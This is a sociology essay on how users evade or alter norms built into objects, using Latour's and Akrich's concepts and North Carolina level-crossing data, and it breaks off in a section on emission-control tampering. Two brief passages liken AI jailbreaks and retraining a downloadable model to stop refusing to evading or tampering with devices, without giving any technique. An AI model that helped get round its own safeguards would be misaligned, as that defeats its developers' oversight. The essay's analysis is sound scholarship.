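# How users get round the norms built into devices, from speed bumps to AI jailbreaks

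## How a rule is built into a thing

A speed bump is a raised strip of concrete or asphalt across a road. It serves the same purpose as a speed-limit sign or a police officer at the kerb. The sign is a request to slow down and the officer can order drivers to, while the bump jolts and may damage a car that crosses it fast. Sociologists of technology often use the bump as an example of a norm that designers have built into an object. Other common examples are door springs and roadside speed cameras.

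People go along with some of these objects, put up with others and find ways round many. Much of the vocabulary for describing this comes from the French sociologists Bruno Latour and Madeleine Akrich, who developed it around 1990 by studying things such as doors, keys, seat belts and electrical equipment.

### The speed bump

In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour describes a speed bump on a university campus. The engineers want drivers to slow down so as not to endanger students, but the bump gives drivers a different reason, which is to protect their cars' suspension. Latour sees these goals as far apart, since the first appeals to morality and reflection and the second to selfishness and reflex. He suspects that many more people respond to the second, "at least in France". The head of the university looks out of her window, sees cars slowing down, and is satisfied whatever the drivers' reasons.

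Concern for the car's suspension gives a driver a reason to slow down only where there is a bump, and little reason even there if the car can take the jolt. A driver who cares about the students has a reason to slow down on the next street as well. With the bump, the engineers have gained compliance from people whom the sign would never have slowed, but the reason it gives them to slow down is unrelated to the rule's purpose of protecting the students.

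Latour (2002) reports that some of his colleagues reproached him for confusing the moral reasons that people owe one another with the merely material workings of objects. He answers that he has long tried to cast doubt on that distinction. The objection seems right about praise and blame, since nobody deserves moral credit for slowing down to spare a shock absorber. It has less force against his description of what happens on the road, where the speed bump does make drivers slow down as the rule requires.

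Latour uses the term *delegation* for what the engineers do when they give a slab of concrete a task that somebody would otherwise have to perform. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) sizes up such a task by imagining what other people or things would have to do if the object were not there. Without the bump, the university would need something like an officer on the spot day and night. Unlike an officer, the bump cannot listen to an excuse or wave an ambulance through. In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour discusses how the people who decided on the bump are absent while their action, finished long ago, still affects today's driver, who has no one to argue with.

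Road engineers have options besides concrete. Latour describes slowing down on a French motorway for a man in a yellow suit and red helmet who was waving a red flag, then realising as he drove past that the man was a machine. He points out that engineers could have made the figure more elaborate, with sensors that sped up its waving whenever cars failed to slow down. They could also have used just a flag, a written sign, or nothing at all if drivers were careful enough to notice the road works. Or they could have laid a bump. He treats these options as points on a continuous range from words to things, and he thinks the engineer's skill lies in moving along that range and exchanging one delegate for another.

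The intermediate points can be surprisingly effective. Latour quotes a *Guardian* report of September 1988 about cardboard police officers that the Danish police had placed at notorious speeding spots near Copenhagen. According to the headline, speeding fell by a third, though this figure comes from a newspaper, not a controlled study. The police planned to replace the cardboard officers with real ones from time to time, so drivers presumably slow down for a cut-out because they think of the real officer who might have stood there.

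Engineers do not always move towards the hard end either. A red light cannot stop a car, yet Latour observes that even Parisian drivers usually respect it, because they imagine collisions and police who are not there. In other cases the rule ends up in the user's body, as with the skills that let a practised driver start an unfamiliar car without the manual.

### Script, prescription, subscription

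Latour defines a *program of action* as the set of written instructions that an analyst can substitute for an object. For the speed bump, the instruction would be to make drivers slow down on campus. *Inscription* means putting such a program into a more durable form. The campus engineers inscribe theirs in concrete, and a city that replaces a traffic policeman with a traffic light inscribes its program in lamps and a timer.

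Inscription produces a *script*, a term Akrich introduced in her chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, edited by Bijker and Law (1992). A script is the scenario of use built into a device, with roles for its users and for other things. The speed bump's script requires a driver who sees the bump in time, brakes that work, an owner who would mind damage to the car, and a road that leaves no room to drive round the end of the bump.

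*Prescription* is the behaviour that a device imposes on or expects from those who deal with it. For a speed bump, it is "slow down before you get to this point". A driver who brakes and rolls over the bump accepts the role in the script, which Latour calls *subscription*. Subscription can be grudging or cheerful, and most drivers who subscribe to a bump have probably never considered whether they agree with it.

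A device can impose requirements well beyond the rule its makers had in mind. Latour's main example is a door. A strong spring will keep a door shut in winter, but it slams the door, so people have to pass through quickly and at a distance from one another. Regular users learn this, but strangers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer prevents slamming by storing energy from the person who pushes the door open and releasing it slowly afterwards, so it needs somebody strong enough to push. Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get in unaided, and anyone carrying parcels had difficulty too. The closer hindered these people although no one had made a rule against them. Someone who wedges such a door open may therefore have no objection to keeping out the cold.

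### Why people and things get the same vocabulary

These terms belong to actor-network theory, a school in the sociology of science and technology that explains events by tracing the links between the people, devices, texts and natural forces that produce them. Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, calls it more a method than an alternative theory of society. Its best-known rule, the principle of symmetry, is that the analyst describes people and things in the same terms and does not decide in advance which of them determined the outcome.

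The reason for the rule is partly practical. Akrich (1991), in *L'analyse socio-technique*, a guide to analysing innovations, compares two power sources intended for Polynesian islands. One was a wind turbine built to standards that required stronger wind than the islands had. The other was a gas generator that ran on coconut fibre, but the people of Bora-Bora preferred better-paid jobs in tourism to gathering the fibre. Akrich treats these as the same kind of failure, although an engineer might call the first technical and the second social, because each design relied on somebody or something that did not do what the design required.

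Symmetry does not require believing that concrete has intentions. *Pandora's Hope* expressly disclaims the aim of extending subjectivity to things or treating people as objects. In *Artifacts and Attachment*, the Dutch philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek (2005) notes that "inscription" looks lopsided, because only human beings can inscribe anything and Latour's standard cases all run from a person's wish to an object's effect. He concludes that the asymmetry is only apparent, since the hydraulic door closer also passes work to people by leaving visitors to supply the energy that shuts the door. Verbeek wants the theory to include such cases, because an analyst who looks only for what designers intended will overlook much of what devices do. The grandmother at the door supports his point. Still, the asymmetry helps identify who is responsible for a rule, because somebody chose to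 lay the bump and a driver can complain to the university.

### The user in the designer's mind

A device can only prescribe conduct if its makers have some idea of who will use it, which is the central point of Akrich's chapter. She argues that designers predict the world their object will enter, including its users' tastes, skills, motives and even political prejudices, and build these predictions into the object's technical content. An observer can sometimes infer the predictions from the shape of a simple tool. She cites a two-handled hoe from Angola, made for women who carry children on their backs, and a labourer's stake that takes two people to drive in.

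In more complicated equipment, the prediction is built into many small decisions. Akrich treats each design decision as a division of tasks between the object and its surroundings. Her example is a solar-powered television for African villages without mains electricity. The inventor expected whole villages to watch together, so he chose a large screen and a powerful amplifier. He expected rough, dusty tracks, so he gave the set a tough casing with very fine grilles. Because he expected skilled repairers to be few and far away, he put the electronics into about half a dozen sealed boxes that slid in and out like drawers. Each box had its own colour mark and plug shape, so that nobody could put it in the wrong slot. A travelling technician would only have to swap boxes until the picture came back, and a central workshop would mend the faulty ones. The design thus split repair work into two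 jobs, and the travelling technician's job required very little skill.

This description presents the television as its inventor saw it. Akrich points out that it does not establish whether the set had a future or was a fantasy. Finding out requires watching the object in use, and her best-known case shows what that can reveal.

Akrich studied a lighting kit made up of a solar panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. It came from a government agency that wanted to promote new sources of energy, meet a need for lighting in poorer countries and help French makers of solar cells find a market. The kit looked very simple in Paris, but in Africa Akrich found that users could hardly do anything with it. The wires had a fixed length and non-standard plugs, so users could not fit the kit to rooms of different sizes. Markets outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or the watertight batteries.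 The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician when something broke, and promised to visit twice a year himself. The only switch was on the lamp, which normally hung out of reach.

The designers had reasons for these choices. Longer wires would have lowered the performance. Alternating current, which local electricians understood, would have required a transformer that used up much of the power. The designers chose the plugs and the sealed batteries, and left out the switch, so that nobody could interfere with the system and damage it. They needed a kit that would work under all circumstances, because their client was the agency that gave it away, not the household that would live with it. Together, these decisions left room only for a docile user. Akrich admits that the importance of the plugs had not occurred to her before she left Paris. It became clear when people tried to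 use the kit in their own rooms and get it repaired.

Latour describes this mismatch as one between the *prescribed user*, whom the device presupposes, and the "user-in-the-flesh", who actually uses it. The two may match so closely that everything goes as planned, or they can be as far apart as the "I" of a novel and the novelist. A traffic light, for example, presupposes people who wait for green, but a pedestrian may cross on red. Designers narrow the gap by relying on what people have learned elsewhere, as road engineers rely on driving lessons, but they cannot be sure of closing it. Akrich and Latour remark in their glossary for Bijker and Law's collection that when everything runs smoothly, an observer cannot tell what a device prescribes from what people would have done anyway. The gap is useful to researchers because the norm in the object becomes visible when somebody fails or refuses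 to fit it.

The households with the lighting kit failed to use it as intended because their rooms were the wrong size, and they had no wish to defy anyone. Other users understand what a designer expects of them and choose to do something else. Akrich and Latour call a course of action that conflicts with the program under study an *antiprogram*, and withdrawal from the prescribed role *de-inscription*.

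They devised these terms for concrete, keys and cables, but language models now show the same gap between the user a designer imagines and how some users actually behave. A language model is a computer program that, after training on a very large body of text, produces text in response to what a user types. Developers train these models to decline some requests, and a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce what its developer trained or set it to withhold. A model's refusal consists of words, as a road sign does, but a user can't get past it just by ignoring it, as a driver can with a sign. Is a person who talks a model out of its refusal doing the same kind of thing as a driver who finds a way past a speed bump?

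## Antiprogram and de-inscription

In Akrich and Latour's glossary for Bijker and Law's collection, what counts as an antiprogram depends on the observer, because the analyst chooses which program to start from. De-inscription is one of several ways people and things can react to what a device prescribes. They may accept the role, try to get out of it, or negotiate by adjusting their own behaviour or the device.

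An analyst can write out an antiprogram as instructions, such as "keep your room key with you when you go out". De-inscription is an event, such as a guest leaving a hotel with the key in his pocket. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

A guest who forgets to hand in his key because he is thinking about his train has left the role that the hotel prescribes, but he has no plan of his own for the key and will hand it over if the clerk calls after him. Another guest may want to keep her key to avoid asking for it at midnight, but hand it in because the clerk is watching. She has an antiprogram but does not carry it out. Latour was in her position the morning he decided to drive without a seat belt, then gave in after twenty seconds of the car's alarm.

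Akrich and Latour do not always distinguish the notions this sharply. Their glossary describes actors as reacting to prescriptions "according to their own antiprograms", which suggests a counter-plan behind every withdrawal. Latour also counts tenants' forgetting to lock their front door as an antiprogram. This looser usage suits a locksmith, who has to deal with an unlocked door whatever the reason. But the reason matters for choosing a remedy, because a reminder may be enough for a forgetful guest, but a guest who wants to keep her key would learn nothing from it.

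*De-scription*, a word from the title of Akrich's chapter, is easy to confuse with de-inscription, but it means the analyst's recovery of the script from a device in use. An engineer turns a request about keys into a lump of metal, and the analyst turns the metal back into the words "do not forget to bring the keys back to the front desk". This takes some disturbance, of which Akrich and Latour list several kinds: the analyst may come to the device as a foreigner or a learner, see it break down, trace its history in the archives, or break its rules on purpose to see what happens. A user's de-inscription can also be the disturbance, as when a sociologist learns what the metal is for by seeing a clerk run after a guest.

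### The door-closer on strike

One freezing February day in Paris, Latour found a handwritten notice on the door of a building where historians of science worked. It said that the "groom", the automatic door-closer, was on strike, and begged people for God's sake to keep the door closed. Latour explains in a note that the hydraulic piston still worked but the spring did not. The spring's part in the script was to pull the door shut, and when it stopped doing so it de-inscribed, in Akrich and Latour's sense of the word, which does not require intent. People were now supposed to do the spring's work, but Latour still found the door open.

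Latour defends the joke that the door-closer was on strike as an exact description of what it was doing. The joke describes the effect well enough, since the work had stopped and somebody else had to do it, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next. Latour mentions a real strike over a door-closer, in which students at a French business school stopped work for five days to get one for their cafeteria. The school could end that strike by meeting the students' demand, but a caretaker with a broken spring can only repair or replace it.

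An antiprogram can also fail because an object it relies on doesn't work as planned. People who want to keep a door open despite its door-closer put a foot or some object in the way, but Latour writes that he has often wedged a door, turned his back, and seen it close again.

### The hotel key

Latour's fullest example of a program meeting an antiprogram is a weighted hotel key, described in *Technology is Society Made Durable* (Latour, 1991), an article in *A Sociology of Monsters*, edited by John Law. A hotel manager wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk whenever they go out. At first only he wants this, and keys keep disappearing. Some guests comply when he asks them aloud, and a few more do when he puts up a written notice that says "please". Finally he has an inventor attach a large metal weight to every key. The weight makes pockets bulge and drags down handbags, so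 guests now go to the desk of their own accord to get rid of it.

Latour calls each addition a *load* on the manager's original statement. The number of loads a manager needs depends on how careless, stubborn or clever his guests are, and on how badly he wants the keys back. A notice has no effect on a guest who forgets it or cannot read the language. The manager could try to make sure that every guest knows the language and the European custom of handing in keys. The manager in the story instead changes the key so that guests who know neither will still hand it in.

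Latour diagrams the story along two dimensions borrowed from linguistics. *Association* (AND) lengthens a sentence, as when a speaker adds "with his friend the plumber" to "the barber goes fishing". *Substitution* (OR) replaces part of it, such as "barber" with "butcher". In the hotel, association means tying more people and things to the manager's wish, and substitution means changing the wish's form, from speech to a painted sign to metal. Linguists can ask a competent speaker whether a new sentence is correct, but hotel keys have no grammar, so the test is whether the new combination holds together in use.

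Each row of the diagram is a new version of the program. People who side with the program are to the left of a dividing line, and those who side with the antiprogram are to the right. Latour gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented.

```
100 guests going out (INVENTED NUMBERS; each letter = 5 guests)
o = leaves the key at the desk    x = takes the key along

OR                          AND -->
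 |  (1) wish only           |xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx     0 / 100
 |  (2) + spoken request    oooo|xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx    20 / 80
 |  (3) + written notice    oooooooo|xxxxxxxxxxxx    40 / 60
 v  (4) + metal weight      ooooooooooooooooooo|x    95 / 5
```

The line moves to the right as guests come over to the manager's side. Latour's rule is that every move to the right requires a move downwards. The manager could not win over another guest just by wanting the keys back more. He had to speak, then pay for a notice, then for an inventor and a supply of weights.

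The manager thinks the five remaining guests are either acting in bad faith or "exceptionally distracted professors". Only the guests acting in bad faith have an antiprogram in the strict sense, but the diagram puts them on the right along with the forgetful ones.

The plus signs also matter, because Latour thinks the weight works only while the manager keeps up everything that came before it. He imagines a second manager who gets tired of asking, stops bothering with notices and relies on the weights alone. A few more guests comply, but he soon gives up in disgust. The guests then cheerfully carry key and weight around the city, and nobody knows what the manager wants. This is a thought experiment, and the opposite result is also easy to imagine, since a pound of metal is a nuisance even to someone who has never seen a notice. A hotel could test this by taking down its notices for a month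 and counting the keys that guests return.

### What the guests are complying with

By step 4 nearly everyone does what the manager wanted, but Latour argues that they are no longer following the original order, which has been "translated, not transmitted". The manager asked guests to leave their keys at the desk, and they now do so to get rid of an awkward object.

In the invented numbers, 40 of the 95 guests who leave their keys at step 4 were already doing so because of the request and the notice. The other 55 heard the same request and read the same notice, but took their keys with them until the manager added the weight. If he went back to ordinary keys, most of those 55 would probably take their keys with them again. His count of returned keys is therefore a measure of how well the weight works, but a poor measure of how many guests accept the rule.

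Each version of the program also assumes a different kind of guest. The spoken request depends on a guest who will listen and remember, the notice on one who can read it, and the weight on one who has small pockets and dislikes carrying things. A hiker with a large rucksack may hardly feel the weight, but might have gladly complied with a polite notice.

### Mechanisms as answers

Guests may still resist after the weight is added to the key. If a guest breaks the ring that joins the two, the inventor can solder it shut, which Latour calls an *anti-anti-program*. A manager determined to lose no keys could post a guard at every door to search people, but he would probably drive his guests away. Most managers stop short of this and accept losing a few keys.

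Latour argues that, in practice, a program of action is a response to an antiprogram, and that each wheel and crank of a mechanism may be there to meet an objection. He compares studying a mechanism by itself to watching only half the court in a tennis match, where one player's movements make no sense. The soldered ring, for example, looks like needless workmanship to anyone who has not heard of guests breaking the old one.

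*Re-inscription* means building such answers into the device. In their glossary, Akrich and Latour describe it as inscription seen as a feedback process, in which a device is rearranged to cope with the contradictory demands of many antiprograms. This usually makes the device more complicated, though designers can also leave the complication to users by expecting them to know more. A car seat belt is complicated because it must hold the driver in a crash but let her reach the radio at other times. It must also be quick to fasten and undo, or people won't wear it. An airline can use a much simpler belt because passengers fasten it only for take-off and landing, and the cabin crew check that they have done so.

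Re-inscription often happens in rounds. To keep cars off the pavement in Paris, the authorities have used a painted line, then a kerb fifteen centimetres high, then heavy blocks too close together for a car to pass between. In Latour's similar example about seat belts, a driver has a mechanic disconnect the sensor that stops the car from starting, and engineers then design a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. Latour also cites Orson Welles's film *Citizen Kane*, in which Kane wants the public to applaud his wife's singing. Kane buys her a theatre, then the newspapers that will review her, then the critics, and finally pays people to attend. The plan fails because his wife gives up singing.

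Kane had dealt with everyone except the person the plan was for, and Latour thinks some such gap always remains. "No artifact is idiot-proof", he writes, because an artefact is only part of a program and of the struggle against many antiprograms. His example is the Berlin key, which a tenant can get back only by relocking the front door behind him. A tenant can still turn the lock while the door is open, and the bolt then stops the door from closing. Similarly, the weight on the hotel's keys works only if there is a desk, somebody to take the keys in, and a guest who would rather not carry it.

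The claim that a mechanism answers an antiprogram is convincing for locks and key weights, which would be pointless if everyone did as the owner wished, but it is harder to apply to every wheel and crank. Latour explains the hinge as a way to get through a wall without knocking a hole in it and rebuilding it. No one was trying to prevent this. The wall's solidity could count as opposition, but then "antiprogram" would mean little more than "difficulty".

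### Whose program is it?

Latour tells the story of the key from the manager's side. He writes of disciplining customers and of their "savagery", and has them surrender at the end. He doesn't ask why guests might want to keep their keys, and he leaves out the clerk who has to take in 95 heavy keys every morning and hand them out again every evening.

Law, who helped to develop actor-network theory, makes this complaint more generally in his introduction to the collection in which the hotel key appeared. Sociologists of technology like to follow an inventor or manager around and describe whatever he deals with. Law thinks this is a good way to discover surprising connections, but that it also leads researchers to see the world through that person's eyes. Their accounts tend to leave out whatever does not concern him. Researchers also prefer to study powerful people, who can usually expect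 their plans to succeed, and Law warns of "the perils of managerialism". Such studies easily miss people with few resources, who have different strategies and lower expectations.

In the same collection, the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star says that she and others like her begin "with the monster, the outcast" instead of the successful organiser. She points out that accounts of great men credit them with work done by secretaries, wives and laboratory technicians, and that the network looks very different once this work is included. The hotel clerk is a small example of what she means.

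Latour replies that he chose the manager's viewpoint as the origin of the diagram and that another analyst can choose a different one. Later in the article he asks analysts to collect and compare different informants' versions, and he tries this on a letter that Louis Pasteur wrote in 1864. Pasteur asked a minister for 2,500 francs to study fermentation, arguing that better wine would help French exports. Latour imagines that further research finds the minister worrying about silk instead, and finds chemists who fear a return to the idea of a special life force and see Pasteur's work as part of what they are fighting. Pasteur's program is then part of an antiprogram for the chemists.

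The same can be done for the hotel by starting with a guest who works late and wants to come and go without asking anyone. Her program is to carry her key, and the notice and the weight belong to the manager's antiprogram. She can respond by buying a bigger bag, prising the ring open or asking for a lighter key. The manager's soldered ring is then a way to counter her response.

So the vocabulary itself does not favour managers. But Law's complaint was about how researchers use it, and Latour never draws the diagram from the guest's side. Drawing it that way also brings out an inequality that remains when the labels are swapped. The manager can alter every key in the building, while the guest can alter only one and risks having to pay for it, yet the diagram gives them equal space.

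In *On recalling ANT*, Latour still rejected the criticism that the theory was managerial or Machiavellian, since its purpose was to learn from people without deciding in advance what their world was like. But he conceded that its terms had got in the way of this. "Antiprogram" is a good example, because it makes whatever the guest does sound like a reaction to the manager. A writer can reduce the problem by saying each time whose program the antiprogram opposes.

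### Does anything fail to fit?

The terms seem able to describe anything a guest might do, so they do not explain what guests actually did. A guest who leaves the key at the desk subscribes, one who takes it on purpose acts on an antiprogram, and one who takes it by mistake de-inscribes. If she saws off the weight, the manager's next move is a re-inscription. If every guest had ignored the weight, Latour could have drawn the line moving to the left.

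Latour reports similar objections. Some critics say that even the most careful description of a case does not explain it. Others compare his networks to the night in which all cows are grey, a phrase Hegel used to mock a philosophy that erased every distinction. Latour answers the first objection by saying that the explanation emerges once the description is "saturated", and that if something is missing, the description is incomplete. This is unlikely to satisfy the critics, because it lets the analyst blame any failure on too little description. He answers the second by saying that networks do differ, though the differences are small and depend on circumstances.

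Latour's better answer is that the theory is a method and was never meant to explain why people behave as they do. *On recalling ANT* compares it to perspective drawing, which tells an artist how to put shapes on paper but not which shapes to draw. Akrich remembers it similarly in *Drawing Bruno Together* (Akrich, Dijstelbloem and colleagues, 2023), a set of recollections of Latour. She recalls that the group's members saw their notions as "descriptive tools" and were surprised that outsiders thought them dogmatic. On this view, the vocabulary is not at fault for fitting every case.

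The answer works, but if the terms are only a notation, calling something de-inscription does not explain why it happened. The explanation has to come from the particular claims an analyst makes with the terms, and these can turn out false. Examples are Latour's claim that the weight fails without the notice and the claim that a guest took the key on purpose.

The program itself needs the same kind of evidence, since the analyst writes it down. Latour acknowledges that the sociologist Harry Collins had pointed out dangers in imagining a device away to see what it does. He defends the method by saying that the instructions can often be read or heard, in manuals, training sessions and designers' plans, or on the wall in the case of the hotel. Where nobody has written anything down, an analyst may attribute to a device a program that its makers never intended, and then find antiprograms among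 people who were not opposing anyone.

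## Getting round a device without altering it

*Evasion* means getting round a device's built-in norm without altering the device, by finding a course of action that its script did not cover. A hotel guest who drops the weighted key into a large rucksack and goes out is practising evasion. A guest who sawed off the weight would be tampering instead.

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope*, Latour describes how people and animals get past an obstacle. They make a detour, use something that can help, then return to their original goal. A chimpanzee that can't reach a banana picks up a stick, and Latour insists that the chimpanzee and the stick reach the banana together. A driver who evades a road device also uses something else, usually a stretch of road that the engineers left open. Engineers can therefore address evasion by changing the road, without trying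 to change the driver's attitude.

### Speed bumps and cushions

If a speed bump stops short of the kerb, a driver can swerve to keep two wheels on the flat strip beside it. A *speed cushion* leaves gaps on purpose. It is a raised block narrower than a traffic lane, and a fire engine's wheels are far enough apart to pass on either side of it. Most cars are narrower, so at least one wheel has to go over the block. Unlike an ordinary bump, the cushion exempts fire engines, but the exemption depends on width rather than urgency, so wide vans get it too. A car driver can also steer one pair of wheels into a gap, which may mean drifting towards oncoming traffic.

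Other drivers cross each bump slowly and speed up until the next one. They accept their role at the bump, but if the engineers wanted slow traffic along the whole street, they evade the program between bumps. Others take a different street. The head of Latour's university, looking out of her window, would count them as a success, but residents of the other street get the extra traffic and have no bump to slow it.

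Engineers who measure speed only at the bump miss most of this. To find out how much the bumps slow traffic overall, they also have to measure speeds midway between bumps and count cars on neighbouring streets before and after the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drivers an hour used to take a street at 50 km/h. After the engineers lay cushions, 60 drivers average 30 km/h, 15 straddle the cushions and average 45, and 25 move to the next street and drive at 50. The average on the treated street falls to 33 km/h, but the average for all 100 drivers falls to about 37. Traffic as a whole is slower than before even though 40 drivers have evaded the cushions, but the next street has gained 25 fast cars an hour.

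### The open lane at a level crossing

Evasion is easier to count at a level crossing, where a driver either waits at a lowered arm or goes past it. The usual gated crossing on an American two-way road has two arms, one on each side of the tracks. Each blocks only the lane leading towards the tracks, so the arms work only if drivers keep to their own lane. A driver can move into the opposite lane to pass the first arm, cross the tracks, and steer back to pass the second.

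Caltrans, California's transport department, counted 593 collisions between trains and vehicles at the state's public crossings from 2000 to 2004. In 26.8% of them, the driver had gone round or through lowered arms. Since 73% of the collisions happened at crossings with arms, most of the collisions at those crossings must have happened some other way.

Sugar Creek Road in Charlotte, North Carolina, has the busiest crossing on the railway between Charlotte and Raleigh, with more than 21,000 vehicles a day. One night in August 1994, a driver pulled out past several waiting cars and went round the barrier arm, then tried to reverse out of the way of a freight train, which hit the car and killed the driver. Over the following years the state set out to improve or close every crossing on the line, and it filmed drivers at several of them before and after fitting new equipment.

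*North Carolina “Sealed Corridor” Phase I, II, and III Assessment* (Bien-Aime, 2009) gives most of the results. At Sugar Creek Road, the state installed *four-quadrant gates*, which have arms across every lane on both sides of the tracks, and violations fell by 86%. Adding dividers that ran 50 to 100 feet down the middle of the road brought the reduction to 98%. Dividers alone reduced violations there by 77%, according to Paul Worley, the director of the state's rail division, in *TR News* (2013). If these percentages are measured from the same baseline, for every 100 violations with ordinary arms there were 23 with dividers, 14 with four-quadrant gates and 2 with both. The trial of longer arms took place at a different Charlotte crossing, Orr Road.

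| Change to the crossing | Path it closes | Fall in violations | Assumed fall in crashes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer arms | Part of the gap beside the arm | 67%, then 84% a year after the first test (Orr Road) | 75% | $5,000 |
| Median divider | Crossing the centre line near the tracks | 77% (Sugar Creek Road) | 80% | $10,000 |
| Cameras and fines | None | 72% (Henderson Street, Salisbury) | 72% | $55,000 |
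| Four-quadrant gates | The opposite lane | 86% (Sugar Creek Road) | 82% | $125,000 |
| Four-quadrant gates and divider | Both of these | 98% | 92% | $135,000 |
| Closing the crossing | The road over the tracks | No violations possible | 100% | $15,000 |
| Bridge or underpass | The road at track level | No violations possible | 100% | $4 million |

The crash figures are weaker evidence than the violation figures. Bien-Aime took most of the crash figures from a federal proposal on train horns and estimated the one for longer arms from those for other devices. But the violation figures compare each crossing before and after treatment with no untreated crossing for comparison, and for most sites Bien-Aime gives percentages without saying how many violations the cameras recorded. The state picked Sugar Creek Road for its heavy traffic but Henderson Street partly for its record of violations,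 so some of the improvement at Henderson Street may have been a return to its usual rate of violations.

Researchers for the Nebraska DOT, another state transport department, got similar results. When they put flexible barriers along the centre line at two crossings, significantly fewer drivers rushed round the arms.

The number of lives saved by the work in North Carolina is less certain. Bien-Aime estimates about 19 by the end of 2004. To get this figure, he multiplied each crossing's earlier death rate by the time since its improvement and subtracted any later deaths. The estimate covers 33 crossings with 48 earlier deaths in total, so one bad crash can shift it considerably. Bien-Aime also applied a federal accident-prediction formula to the same crossings and got only about two lives saved over five years. Almost nine of the 19 come from crossings that the state closed.

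### More parts or fewer?

Latour's hotel manager deals with each kind of resistance by adding something, and much of what North Carolina did follows that pattern. The dividers and the extra gate arms each block a way round the original pair of arms. At Henderson Street, the state tried cameras and fines in 1998, then installed four-quadrant gates in 2004.

The closures are an exception, because drivers cannot go round the arms at a crossing that no longer exists. The state closed more than forty crossings on the line, at about $15,000 each. In Latour's AND/OR diagram, a closure could count as a substitution, but it is not an addition. It also shifts the burden to people who never broke the rule. The state considered a crossing redundant if there was another within a quarter of a mile on the same street network, so drivers who had always waited for trains now had to take a longer route. Before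 choosing which crossings to close, planners had to check school-bus routes, emergency routes and the effect on local business.

A closure also has to leave no gaps that drivers can get through. WSOC-TV, a local station, filmed a Charlotte crossing that crews had blocked off while they tore up the track. Many drivers, including those of three school buses and three city buses, went past the "road closed" signs and through a small opening in the barriers. Shortly before seven in the morning, the crew rearranged the barricades to make this harder. People who evade a closure need not be reckless. The bus drivers may have guessed that no train was coming, and none could have come because the track was torn up.

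The state's choice of addition often depended on the shape of the road. Dividers need a stretch of road without side streets or driveways. Where there is none, four-quadrant gates are an option. Engineers avoided longer arms where they would have blocked a nearby street or driveway. So two crossings could get different equipment the following year even if drivers had gone round the arms in exactly the same way at both.

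Some towns added arms to qualify for a *quiet zone*, a stretch of railway where trains do not routinely sound their horns at crossings. Their decision had little to do with drivers' resistance. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates safety on American railways, accepts dividers as one of the measures that can qualify a crossing for such a zone, but Bien-Aime notes that many communities wanting one have chosen four-quadrant gates despite the expense.

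At Orr Road, the reduction in violations grew from 67% to 84% as drivers got used to the longer arms. If every new device provoked new tricks, violations should have crept back up. Perhaps drivers who had failed to get round the arms gave up trying, or perhaps some of them moved to another crossing. We can't tell which from one site observed for about a year, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will keep looking for a way round.

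### The driver between the gates

Preventing each further violation costs much more as violations become rarer. According to the figures for Sugar Creek Road, dividers prevent 77 of every 100 violations for $10,000. Adding four-quadrant gates prevents another 21 for a further $125,000, about 46 times as much per violation.

Some of the divider's drawbacks fall on other road users. Mobile homes and other wide loads have to get over the crossing, so the divider's posts bend and spring back, and its base is low enough to drive over. A determined car driver can drive over it too.

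The most serious danger from four-quadrant gates could be to a driver who is already on the tracks when the arms come down, perhaps because the car has stalled or the traffic ahead has stopped. At a crossing with only two arms, the exit lane stays open, so an impatient driver can use it to get round the arm and a trapped driver can leave through it once the traffic moves. Four-quadrant gates block that lane for both drivers because, by the definition in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Four quadrant gates*, they stop road users from leaving the crossing as well as entering it.

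Engineers can lower the exit arms a few seconds after the entry arms, but a quick driver can slip across in that time. They can also bury wire loops in the road to detect a car on the tracks and keep the exit arms up until it has gone. Sixty-nine crossings on the line between Chicago and St Louis have four-quadrant gates with such detectors. The added equipment can break down, and one estimate based on the railway's maintenance records was that these breakdowns would delay each planned high-speed train by about a minute.

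Faults matter more when drivers cannot get round the gates. If an ordinary pair of arms sticks down, a driver who can see that the line is clear may still get past, although this is against the rule. Four-quadrant gates that stick can close the road to everybody, including an ambulance crew. North Carolina put up signs with a free telephone number for reporting faults, and installed equipment at some crossings that alerts railway staff automatically. Both measures still depend on people to respond and repair the gates.

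### How much compliance survives

When people get round a device, they show which paths its designers left open, whether knowingly or not. The engineers who lay speed cushions leave the gaps deliberately, and anyone who installs two arms on a two-way road can see that the opposite lane is open. These designers left the path open because closing it would have cost too much or kept out someone who needed to get through. The work crew in Charlotte, however, probably did not expect buses to squeeze through their barricade.

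A device can also change people's behaviour without physically stopping them from breaking a rule. In August 2016 the city of Orlando, Florida, began sending violation notices to drivers photographed breaking the rules at a level crossing. The Federal Railroad Administration compared two weeks of violations in April 2016 with two weeks in April 2018. The average hourly rate fell from 6.03 violations per activation of the warning signals to 4.99, a 17.2% reduction. Changes in traffic over the two years might account for some of the difference.

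An average of this kind counts a driver who passes the arm with the train still a minute away the same as one who clears the tracks with a second to spare. The first drivers to give up the practice may well be the cautious ones, so the remaining 2% of violations at Sugar Creek Road could carry much more than 2% of the original danger. Two other crossings on the same line, at Fifth Street and Salem Street, had no recorded deaths from 1987 until the state installed four-quadrant gates, and each had one death afterwards.

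## Altering the device

*Tampering* means altering a device so that its built-in norm no longer operates. In Latour's example, a mechanic tampers with a car by disconnecting its seat-belt sensor.

A driver can go round the arm at a level crossing without tools or training, but he has to do it again for the next train. Altering a device has a lasting effect, whether that means disconnecting a sensor or retraining a downloadable language model to stop refusing requests. Tampering usually takes skill, so most people who want it done have to find a supplier. A supplier who has worked out how to alter one device can sell the method to everyone who owns the same make and model.

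Tampering is also easier to outlaw than most kinds of evasion, because an inspector can find an altered part months later and suppliers keep invoices. The US Clean Air Act forbids anyone to knowingly "remove or render inoperative" a vehicle's emission controls. A separate clause forbids making, selling or installing parts whose main effect is to defeat those controls.

### Diesel pickups

A modern American diesel pickup has several devices for cleaning its exhaust. One sends part of the exhaust back through the engine, a filter traps soot, and a catalyst breaks down nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Software controls these devices, and a diagnostic system warns the driver when something needs repair. Truck makers fit the equipment to meet Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits, so the program of action they inscribe is the government's.

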